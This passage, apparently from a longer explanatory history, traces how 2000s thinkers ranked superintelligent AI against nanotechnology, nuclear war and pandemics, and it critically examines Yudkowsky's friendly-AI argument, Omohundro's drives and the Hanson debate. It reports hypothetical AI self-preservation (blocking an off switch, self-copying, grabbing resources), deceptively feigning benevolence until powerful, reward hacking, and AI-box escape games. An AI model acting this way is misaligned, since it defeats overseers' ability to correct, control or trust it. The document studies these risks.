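# How the Risk of Superintelligent AI Was Ranked Against Nanotechnology and Other Threats in the Late 2000s

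## Superintelligence, nanotechnology and the idea of existential risk in the 2000s

During the 2000s a small group of philosophers, engineers and writers on the future tried to work out which dangers could end humanity and how they compared. The list already included nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. The group added two technologies that nobody had built: machines far more intelligent than any person, and molecular machines able to assemble almost anything, including copies of themselves. Some members, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals could destroy humanity, and that its makers would have to design it to be friendly before they built it. Few people outside these circles paid attention. How AI ranked against the other threats, and why it drew so little concern, then became separate questions.

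### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The vocabulary of the debate comes largely from *Existential Risks*, a paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002). It describes the size of a risk along three dimensions: scope (how many people it threatens), intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and probability. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, which makes six categories. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

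Bostrom's definition covers lost potential as well as extinction. It includes futures in which humanity survives but never recovers, or develops along a narrow path that shuts off most of what it could have become. He called sudden extinctions "bangs", whether caused by accident or malice, and his main AI and nanotechnology disasters were in this group. He used "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers" for futures in which people or their successors live on but lose most of what was possible.

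A global catastrophic risk is a broader category than an existential risk. It covers any risk of very great worldwide harm, with deaths in the millions or billions, whether or not humanity survives. In the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), the nuclear policy specialist Joseph Cirincione described one such risk, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The war could cause an estimated 31 million casualties on the subcontinent, and smoke from as few as 100 weapons could disturb the climate for a decade or more and spread starvation far beyond the region. Bostrom had used a war between the same two countries as an example of a risk that is not existential, because humanity's potential would survive it. An asteroid several kilometres across counts as an existential risk because it could kill everyone.

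Probability in this scheme means the best current subjective estimate. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people at the time could not be sure. There is no accident record for technologies that do not exist, so any probability given for AI or molecular nanotechnology in these years was also subjective.

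### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human ability in practically every kind of thinking that matters. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) called such a system an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Its successors would be better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

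Later discussion focused on that proviso, but Good did not emphasize it. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He had been more guarded in 1959, when he wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings (quoted in lukeprog 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline posted on the forum Less Wrong).

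The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working. He thought it could come about through AI, large computer networks, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He listed the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results. He also doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman intelligence confined, because one that thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually give them helpful advice that also led to its release.

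Neither Good nor Vinge had measurements. The argument holds only if each round of improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder, and Good asserted that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Vinge was more careful, writing that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, computers might stall well short of the brain and the runaway would never start. He also repeated the writer Charles Platt's jibe that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years. Good had thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century, and a sceptic in 2005 could fairly hold that failed prediction against the idea. The definition changed little. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

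### Molecular nanotechnology

The other imagined technology was nanotechnology. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, the American engineer Eric Drexler recalled that he introduced the term in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986) to describe the physicist Richard Feynman's idea of tiny machines that make products with every atom in its intended place. Drexler also imagined a disaster caused by machines of this sort that could copy themselves. In the University of Toronto Magazine's account, these replicators, powered by sunlight and carried on the wind, feed on naturally occurring chemicals, consume every living thing on Earth and leave a "grey goo" behind.

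In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper on how to manufacture safely with molecular machines. The Foresight Institute's press release, *Institute of Physics Publishes Article on Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), presented it as a scientific reply to the "overactive fear" of runaway replicators. The phrase "grey goo" stayed in use even after Drexler, who coined it, came to call the idea an obsolete distraction. He still thought that advanced nanotechnologies raised serious concerns.

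Meanwhile "nanotechnology" had acquired a second meaning. Industry and government used it for materials with structures a few billionths of a metre across, such as the fine particles that manufacturers put into coatings and cosmetics. These materials exist, and their dangers are of a familiar type that can be regulated without considering human extinction. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written with the Royal Academy of Engineering, called for immediate research into the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment and for regulation to control exposure to them. Drexler's molecular nanotechnology remained a proposal. The double meaning makes old surveys hard to interpret, because a respondent who ticked "nanotechnology" may have meant either.

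### Bill Joy's essay of 2000

In the spring of 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, discussed the two technologies together for a wide readership in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an article in *Wired*. According to The Register (2000), Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication. He grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as "GNR" and thought they were more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction, partly because they would not require massive resources.

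Joy proposed limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (quoted in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk by Beard and Torres, 2024). The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) answered that the developments were inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. He also remarked that the warnings were not entirely new and had drawn attention because of Joy's credibility.

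The grouping fit AI poorly, since it put robots beside viruses and nanobots as things that are dangerous because they multiply. Good and Vinge had been writing about a machine that outthinks people, which would be a problem even if only one ever existed. The difference also matters for safety, because engineers could leave self-replication out of a molecular machine and still have something useful, as Bostrom pointed out, but they have no such option with an AI's intelligence.

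### The organisations and the Oxford conference

Much of the later discussion came from four small organisations. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on friendly AI. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix was director of research, concentrated on molecular manufacturing. Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes set up the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank with roots in transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Bostrom also established the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. It was the only one of the four inside a university, and its web page for the *Global Catastrophic Risks* programme lists the subject as one of four the institute pursued.

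That institute held a conference in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008, with a programme that included both newer and older dangers. Cirincione spoke on nuclear war, and other speakers covered nuclear terrorism, the influenza of 1918, engineered viruses, comets and asteroids. The heading "Unintended Consequences" included talks by Mike Treder and Phoenix on molecular manufacturing and by Yudkowsky on artificial intelligence, as well as a talk on climate change. In an interview before the event, published by Patterson (2008) in *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, Bostrom separated the risks by when they might arise. He ranked nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and pandemic disease high among near and medium-term catastrophes, and described advanced nanotechnology and superintelligent machines as risks from technologies that people might yet develop.

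The evidence presented at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference varied in quality. The astronomer David Morrison reported that a telescope survey had already catalogued more than 80 per cent of the most dangerous near-Earth asteroids. Treder and Phoenix warned that nanotechnology could bring an arms race leading to global war, economic disruption and worldwide oppressive government, but conceded that nobody knew how long it would take to arrive. Yudkowsky gave no estimate in his abstract. He described intelligence as hard to analyse but argued that this was no reason to ignore it, since intelligence had produced human civilisation. Hughes cautioned that talk of technological utopia and apocalypse can repeat the habits of millennial religion, including fatalism and excessive pessimism, and he wanted people to separate sober assessments from those habits.

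The organisers also ran an informal survey of attendees. The book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, appeared the same year with a foreword by Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. Its three main parts cover risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts.

Beard and Torres treat this period as the first of three "waves" in the study of existential risk. Scientists had written about nuclear winter, pollution and asteroid impacts for decades, usually one threat at a time. In a 2003 book, Rees put the odds of civilisation surviving the century at about one half, a figure that Beard and Torres consider of little scientific value. They date the unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper because it looked at all the threats together and judged them by how much they would harm the long-term future. In their account, the first wave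 rested on transhumanism and a form of utilitarianism in which more happy lives always make a better world, two commitments that most people do not share. They blame those commitments for the field's narrow focus on a few technological risks and its difficulty working with outsiders.

They also criticise its method, which sorted disasters by their main cause and looked for ways to interrupt each causal chain. Later researchers have moved towards studying how threats combine and how vulnerable societies are to them. Threats have to be treated as separate before they can be ranked, so the first wave's method made the comparisons of the 2000s possible. It also tends to hide cases in which one danger contributes to another. Treder and Phoenix, for instance, listed radically enhanced intelligence among the dangers of molecular manufacturing.

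### Probability, severity and priority

People arguing over where to rank AI among other threats often mixed up how likely a disaster was, how bad it would be and how much attention, money or effort it should get.

A probability estimate means little unless it specifies an outcome and a period. The chance that AI causes some large accident by 2100 differs from the chance that it ends humanity by 2030. An estimate is also only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. At the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg argued that a calculated probability is the probability of the event given that the calculation is sound. If a physicist calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, and arguments of that kind turn out to be flawed one time in a thousand, the figure is a poor guide to the true risk. Their example was the safety case for the Large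 Hadron Collider, but the point applies equally to confident dismissals and confident forecasts of superintelligence.

Ranking risks by severity can produce a different order from ranking them by probability. A regional nuclear war may be far more likely than an extinction-level impact, but the impact is worse on Bostrom's scale because it is an existential risk. How much worse depends largely on the weight someone gives to the generations who would never live. Someone who counts only people alive today will see a smaller gap between a catastrophe that kills most of them and one that kills them all.

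Priority depends on both answers and on what an extra person or an extra pound could achieve. Bostrom had already treated a risk as more serious, other things equal, if human action could change its probability. The effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, later asked how important, neglected and tractable each problem is. Beard and Torres report that many of its members put AI safety first because they thought their resources would achieve more there, even if they didn't necessarily think AI was the most likely cause of a global catastrophe. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog quotes, Good had reasoned similarly that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was not too early to discuss safeguards.

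So someone at Oxford in 2008 could consistently have thought that nuclear war was much more likely than a badly programmed superintelligence, that the superintelligence would be worse, and that the next grant should go to disarmament because nobody could yet say what useful AI research the money would fund.

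## The argument that a superintelligence must be designed to be friendly

Yudkowsky set out his case for friendly AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Ćirković edited. He had worked on the problem since at least June 2001, the date that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives for version 1.0 of his *Creating Friendly AI*. When he wrote the chapter, he still knew of no major work on the global risks of AI that he could cite, so he drew most of his argument from evolutionary biology, physics and engineering. The argument has four premises and a conclusion, though he did not write it as a list.

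1. Possible minds vary far more than human minds do. Nobody can work out what an AI would aim at by asking what a person would aim at in its place.
2. Intelligence is the source of human power, provided that the word covers everything the human brain does better than an animal's, and not only book learning. A system with much more of it could overpower humanity.
3. An AI that improves its own design might become far more intelligent very quickly. People might then have no time to correct a mistake.
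4. Goals do not become benevolent by themselves. An AI could grow more capable without coming to care about people.
5. The makers of such an AI must therefore understand what safe goals are, and know how to build them in, before they create it.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If self-improvement were slow, engineers could release an AI, watch for harm and repair it, as they do with other products. If intelligence gave little power, a badly designed AI would do only minor harm.

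The argument does not require an AI to be hostile. Yudkowsky used the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a superintelligence will do something because it could. In his example, someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes, but gives no reason why it would bake them. People make the same mistake when they predict that AI will wipe out humanity, or cure all diseases, just because it could.

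### The variety of minds and the power of intelligence

Yudkowsky first explained why human minds are so alike in order to show how much minds could differ. If an organ needs ten genes to work, and half the population carries each gene independently of the others, an individual has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having all ten. Natural selection can hardly favour an organ that almost never works. Complicated machinery, including the brain, therefore has to be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. People in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions.

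Engineers are under no such constraint. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He blamed the assumption that they would be alike on people's habit of understanding other minds by imagining themselves in their place.

This removes a reason for expecting an AI to share human aims, but it doesn't show that the AIs people actually build will lack them. Builders don't choose at random from all possible designs. In a commentary printed with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), the philosopher Colin Allen made the related point that engineers, like evolution, modify designs they inherit. The range of likely AIs is much narrower than the range of possible ones, and whether it includes many friendly ones depends on which designs the builders start from.

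Yudkowsky thought people underestimated intelligence because the word made them think of Einstein, or of a brilliant professor who earns much less than a duller executive. In his view, persuasion, social skill and strategy also happen in the brain, and no chimpanzee runs a company. He rejected the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun, since it took intelligence to invent guns. On a scale from an amoeba to a human, he thought, the whole distance from the village idiot to Einstein is a small dot.

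A fair objection is that a single superior brain might still achieve much less than a civilisation. People ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today, as Yudkowsky himself pointed out, but far less power. Most of the gain since then came from knowledge that large populations accumulated and passed on. Human brains made that accumulation possible, since no other species has managed it, but it also took many people.

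Yudkowsky's answer relied partly on speed. Neurons are slow compared with what physics allows, and he calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through a subjective year every 31 seconds. Such a mind would look for tools that worked at its own pace. He suggested molecular nanotechnology, and imagined the mind developing it in about a week by ordering custom-made proteins from laboratories. He admitted that this was only a story he had thought of, and he warned elsewhere in the chapter that every added detail makes a story less probable. The general claim that a very fast and able mind would find some way to act on the world is more plausible than the week-long route, but harder to test.

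### Self-improvement as a chain reaction

The chapter's best-known comparison is with the first nuclear reactor. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from the atom as "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite in layers on a squash court. Whether the pile could sustain a chain reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, and the next day the pile ran as he had predicted.

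That threshold matters because the effect of *k* compounds, so that one original fission leads to *k* to the power *n* fissions in the *n*th round. Yudkowsky compared a *k* of 0.9994 with a *k* of 1.0006. At 0.9994, each round is slightly smaller than the last, and the total number of fissions, including the original, is 1 + *k* + *k*² and so on. This adds up to 1/(1 − *k*), or about 1,670 fissions, by the time the reaction dies out. At 1.0006, the number of fissions per round doubles about every 1,155 rounds, and the total grows without limit until something else stops the reaction.

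In the Chicago pile those rounds were short. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the doubling time as two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, a factor of 16,384, which matches the 16,000-fold rise the supplement reports. With *k* about an eighth of one per cent lower, at 0.9994, the same number of rounds would have reduced a burst of fissions to roughly one sixteen-thousandth of its starting level.

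Yudkowsky compared an AI's self-improvements to fissions in a nuclear pile. If each improvement leads on average to slightly less than one more, the process fades, but if it leads to slightly more than one, the process runs away. He concluded that slow progress by researchers can still produce a sudden change in an AI, just as the physicists added layers steadily and only the last one took the pile past the threshold. He also concluded that the pace of AI research is a poor guide to how fast a working AI would be, just as the years it took to build a reactor were a poor guide to how fast neutrons move.

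He thought human evolution offered a second example. Selection acted on our ancestors' brains fairly steadily for millions of years, yet people went from living in caves to building skyscrapers in a very short time by evolutionary standards. The human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with a prefrontal cortex about six times as large.

The comparison shows that a runaway is possible, but not how likely it is. Fermi could calculate *k* from theory before the pile reached the threshold. He also knew that a further increase of 0.65 per cent in *k* would make the pile "prompt critical", meaning that the reaction would grow far faster because it no longer had to wait for the small share of neutrons that emerge late. Nobody could calculate or measure *k* for an AI's self-improvement.

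There is also no reason to think that *k* would stay the same. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Suppose that *k* starts at 1.0006 and falls by 0.0001 with every doubling. Growth then stops after six doublings, at 64 times the starting level, far short of 16,000. In his chapter, Yudkowsky called sharp jumps in intelligence the most probable outcome, but conceded that he had no precise calculation to support this. He was more tentative five years later in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which treated the returns from reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence as a set of open questions.

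### Technical failure and philosophical failure

If a superintelligence's goals do not become benevolent by themselves, its designers have to make them benevolent. Yudkowsky described two ways they could fail. In a technical failure, the system does not do what its designers think it does. In a philosophical failure, it does what they intended, but the intention was bad.

Yudkowsky took his example of a technical failure from a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested that machines could learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers could then hard-wire the result as the emotional values of more intelligent machines. Those machines would find human happiness rewarding and work to produce it. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a network trained to tell smiles from frowns gave a high score to a microscopic picture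 of a smiling face. The AI could get its reward only by pleasing people while it was weak, but once it was superintelligent, it could get far more by covering the galaxy with tiny molecular smiles.

Testing may not reveal such a failure. Yudkowsky told a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about an American army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it then sorted the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried the system, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing it on the other half of the photographs had not exposed the problem, because both halves shared the same flaw. Similarly, an AI tested while it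 was weaker than its makers would be outside those test conditions once it became stronger than them.

Hibbard objected in his *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from reward, with one kind of neural network. *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's post in response, quotes Hibbard's further argument that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser of human expressions that is more accurate than any person and would not be fooled by pictures of smiley faces.

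Hibbard is probably right about accuracy, but a superintelligent system could distinguish a molecular picture from a happy person and still produce pictures if its goal rewards them. Yudkowsky argued that the programmers do not hand the code to the AI for correction, because the code is the AI. The disagreement is therefore about timing. Hibbard's plan works if the makers can install an accurate recogniser as the goal while they can still change the system, but not if the AI becomes able to resist changes while its goal is still crude. By 2004 Hibbard had replaced his original design with one in which human agreement helps teach the machine what happiness is.

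The chapter illustrates philosophical failure with an AI that someone programs to bring about communism. Yudkowsky noted that many early communists were honest and intelligent idealists who did not have the Soviet example to warn them. If programmers with their beliefs had built a superintelligence that faithfully put communism into practice, people would not be better off, even though the code had no bugs. The programmers' mistake would be choosing a means, a particular political system, instead of the end it was supposed to serve. He thought that a programmer who chose libertarianism or any other favourite system would make the same mistake.

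Yudkowsky argued that intelligence would not correct a mistaken goal the way it would correct a false belief. If programmers who believed that the Sun goes round the Earth built an AI that reasoned well from evidence, it would eventually discover their mistake. But an AI with the goal of establishing communism would use whatever it learned to establish communism more effectively. He added that the two kinds of failure are not sharply separated, since people often need technical understanding to see what they have really asked for.

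Yudkowsky also thought that a safe design should not depend on outside controls, such as the makers' ability to watch the AI against its will, rewrite it, threaten it with force or control a button that dispenses reward. He had tried to make a similar point about confinement with his "AI box" experiments, games in which he played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Timelines Wiki lists two games in 2002, and in both the gatekeeper let the AI out. Two games between people are weak evidence about machines, but they count against the confident claim that no sensible person would ever release the AI.

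### Omohundro's drives

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a superintelligence with an odd but harmless goal should concern us. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he took a chess-playing robot as his example and concluded that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. By "drives" he meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", rather than instincts or anything that has to be programmed.

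He explained the reasoning in a talk in Memphis in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An intelligent system, in his definition, takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether engineers build it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. One useful action is to improve its own software, because better software helps with everything it does later. But a careless change might alter its goal, which would be a disaster by the standard of its present goal. The system therefore has reason to work out exactly what its goal is and to protect it.

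Omohundro expected the result to look like the rational agent of economic theory, which assigns a number, or utility, to every outcome and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. A system with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. He described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore keeps driving in a circle, burning fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. Firms and animals with such inconsistencies lose out when a rival exploits them, but a system that can inspect its own design could find and remove them first.

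The robot would then have a reason to protect itself, even without a fear of death. Suppose it values only games won and expects to win 1,000 more if it stays on. If blocking its off switch raises its chance of staying on from 10 to 20 per cent, blocking gains it an average of 100 games. The robot does better to block the switch whenever doing so loses it fewer than 100 games. It has a similar reason to acquire resources, because more computers, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and a utility function that counts only chess games puts no value on the people who own them.

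Omohundro allowed for exceptions, since a system might delete part of its goal to save storage space or adopt a taste for retaliation to deter an enemy. Some goals do not produce the drives at all. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to consume as little as it can, and another that aims to be as stupid as it can. Few people would pay for such systems, so these cases offer little reassurance.

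The argument has a larger gap where it moves from economic theory to machines. The theorem he cited shows that an agent nobody can exploit behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. It does not show that a system built by engineers will become such an agent. To conclude that, he also had to assume that the system reviews its own design and finds the repairs worth the effort. A chess program that only chooses moves on a board has no representation of its off switch and no way to act on it. The argument therefore applies to systems that plan in the real world and understand their own situation. For those systems it is hard to dismiss, and it explains how an AI with no ill will could come into conflict with people.

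### Hanson's objection that many actors would share the growth

The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, disputed the idea that one AI could suddenly surpass everyone else. He and Yudkowsky debated it in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden, runaway increase in an AI's intelligence.

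Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were investors reading a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company would develop a set of tools that were good for improving one another, keep the improvements to itself, and use each generation of tools to build the next. It would emerge only when its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working and why, if it sounded absurd, it would become reasonable when the company was a small team of AIs.

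Hanson thought there had already been something close to a test of whether a team could take over by improving its own tools. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who understood the possibilities of computers earlier than almost anyone, proposed using them to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 his group showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the group did not take over anything, and by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argued that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a wide community of builders and users.

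Hanson also listed conditions that make the winner of a technological race more or less dominant. A winner gains more when success depends on a few crucial choices and when winning once makes it easier to win again. It gains less when competitors buy from one another, share standards and learn one another's secrets. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry spread their benefits much more widely. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information having become harder to contain.

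Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was incomplete because the tools got better but the people using them had the same brains as before. He saw the same pattern throughout the history of life. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies without changing much itself, and human brains produced science without being rebuilt. An AI that rewrote its own code, however, would be improving its own ability to make improvements. He expected its progress to be either flat, if the AI was too weak to help itself, or explosive. To those who thought each step would be much harder than the last, he replied that natural selection had applied roughly constant pressure to the human line and had not needed exponentially more time for each gain.

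This did not persuade Hanson. He said that he was using ideas about innovation that economists had tested for decades, while Yudkowsky was relying on a new, untested theory. He was right about that, and Yudkowsky conceded that his own analogies were good for qualitative predictions at best. But Engelbart is a single case, and his tools could not replace the people who used them, as the machine in Yudkowsky's scenario could. His failure is good evidence against expecting too much from clever tools, but much weaker evidence about such a machine.

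The two men were closer on overall speed than the word "foom" suggests. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later critique, quotes Hanson's view that some time in the next few centuries the world economy will probably enter a transition lasting about a decade, and may then double every few months instead of every fifteen years, as it does now. Doubling every three months would make the economy sixteen times larger in a year, compared with growth of nearly 5 per cent a year at the current rate. But Hanson doubted that a single project would capture all of this growth.

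If many AIs grow together, it may be enough for most of them to be friendly. Researchers could copy one another's successes, and governments could penalise those whose systems cause harm. If one AI gets far ahead, it has to be friendly on the first attempt. Yudkowsky proposed preparing for sudden growth because a plan that assumes slow growth fails disastrously if growth is fast, while techniques good enough for a single decisive AI would still be useful if there were many. This is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, but work on one decisive AI takes people and money away from the laws, standards and shared research that would matter more in Hanson's scenario of many AIs.

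### Designing safety before the architecture is known

Another objection is that safe goals matter, but it is unclear how anyone could design them for a machine that does not exist. Allen compared Yudkowsky's advice to choose the right target and avoid unexpected behaviour with the stockbroker's rule to buy low and sell high. Both are sound but offer no starting point. The dangers may depend on whether an AI reasons from explicit rules or learns from the bottom up, and on whether it is descended from self-driving cars or military robots. Allen also complained that Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004, although researchers had since proposed specific architectures for well-behaved autonomous systems.

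Hanson's version of this objection was about timing. In an interview that the research group AI Impacts later published, he agreed that AI would deserve a fair amount of effort at some point but thought now was probably not the right time.

Yudkowsky tried to answer such objections in his chapter. He expected no clear warning before the first powerful AI and thought the mathematics of friendliness would take years to develop, so waiting for the architecture would mean starting too late. He agreed that the confused state of AI research made the work harder but denied that this was a reason to put it off. Omohundro's reasoning partly supports him, since it applies to any system that plans and can modify itself, whatever it is built from. Researchers also had a few theoretical models to study, such as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites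 itself only after proving that the change is an improvement.

These replies defend some early research better than they defend a complete design. A general result about self-modifying systems may survive a change of architecture, but a method for putting human values into one kind of program probably will not. The research agenda was also slow to take shape, so outsiders who asked in 2008 exactly what they should work on had a fair complaint. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) reports that in October 2013 Yudkowsky's next actions still included describing a number of open problems in friendly AI as quickly as possible.

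### The Singularity Institute's short version

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) condensed the case into a few pages for the Singularity Institute in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, since few people outside the field were likely to read a long academic chapter. They left out the examples of the nuclear reactor, the tanks and the smiling faces. Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", they dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and turned to Omohundro's point about resources. A superintelligence might have other uses for the scarce resources that people need to survive, and could, for instance, harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy.

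They added that an AI with unsafe goals might make testing even less reliable by imitating benevolence until it was powerful, because its makers would destroy it if it showed its aims too early. This deception would be deliberate, unlike the tank detector's accidental error.

A story about Gandhi was used to explain why an AI's goals might remain stable. Gandhi does not want to kill people, so if someone offers him a pill that would make him want to, he will refuse it. In the same way, an AI that begins with friendly goals should decline to change them, provided that it can foresee the effects of its changes. Its makers therefore have to choose an AI that prefers the right things from the start, and need not add a conscience to hold it back from what it prefers. The institute hoped to prove something about what such a system was trying to do, even if nobody could predict the results. For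 example, someone who inspected Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not have proved that it would beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but could have found that it searched for winning positions.

According to the summary, the right goals are hard to specify because human values are complicated, change over time, and cannot be listed by looking inward. An AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested an AI that learns values from people and does what they would have asked for if they had known more and thought longer. This is meant to avoid the philosophical failure of fixing a means in advance, but it leaves open whose wishes count and what happens if better-informed people still disagree.

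The summary also makes weaker claims. Yudkowsky had called sudden jumps the most probable outcome, whereas the summary says that an intelligence explosion "may be sudden" and that an AI could run out of easy improvements. It also says that nobody knows how to build human-level AI or can be confident that it will arrive within a few decades. Readers only had to accept that human-level AI might come in the medium term and that the stakes were very large. This was easier to defend than the chapter's position, but it gave sceptical readers less reason to put AI ahead of existing dangers.

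The institute did not want to stop AI. In response to Bill Joy's call for restrictions, it argued that a well-designed AI could help eradicate disease and reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also argued that countries would struggle to enforce a treaty because the benefits of AI were so tempting.

### The premises and present AI systems

Yudkowsky has since given up that hope of building a friendly AI first. In September 2025, Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* reported on his book with Soares. The two ruled out building the technology more slowly or differently, and wanted even companies devoted to safe superintelligence to shut down. In 2008 he had thought that halting a technology usually required everyone to agree, which he considered impossible.

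Present systems support some parts of the old argument. The leading ones are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of data, and their developers cannot tell what a system's goals are by reading its code. Yudkowsky had warned that AI might be built in roughly this way, by accumulating methods that work without anyone deeply understanding why. But these systems learn largely from human writing, so they start much closer to human thought than a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would, though a system that has learned to describe human values has not necessarily adopted them.

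The idea of a small group overtaking the world has aged less well. *Foom & Doom 1* recalls scenarios, once common, in which a small team with very little computing power went from an unimpressive system to a superintelligence in days, weeks or perhaps months. The leading systems of the mid-2020s came from large organisations with enormous amounts of hardware, and several competitors produced comparable ones. Hanson's expectations have held up better here. Later self-improvement could still be sudden, because Yudkowsky's threshold may lie ahead, and a large company could cross it just as a small team could.

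Whether goals are independent of intelligence remains in dispute. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he did not know whether they are independent in the sense that will matter in practice, and that he was much less confident of doom than the book's authors.

Other recent writers accept the possibility of rapid progress but worry about more than an AI's goals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of takeover by the people who control a superintelligence, as well as by the AI itself. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an unlikely but serious outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy in few hands and breaks democratic institutions. An AI that did exactly what its owners intended could still bring about either a human takeover or the outcome Carvalho describes.

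## How AI was weighed against nanotechnology, pandemics and nuclear war

Someone who accepted Yudkowsky's argument about friendly AI could still doubt that AI should rank above nuclear weapons, which already existed, or pandemics, which had already killed millions. Writers who compared the threats in the 2000s asked how likely each disaster was this century and whether anyone would survive it. They also asked whether it would require malice or only a mistake, how many people were already working to prevent it, and whether preventing it would help with the other threats. AI looked like a minor worry by some of these criteria and the main one by others, so much of the disagreement came from how much weight people gave each criterion.

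### The grounds of comparison

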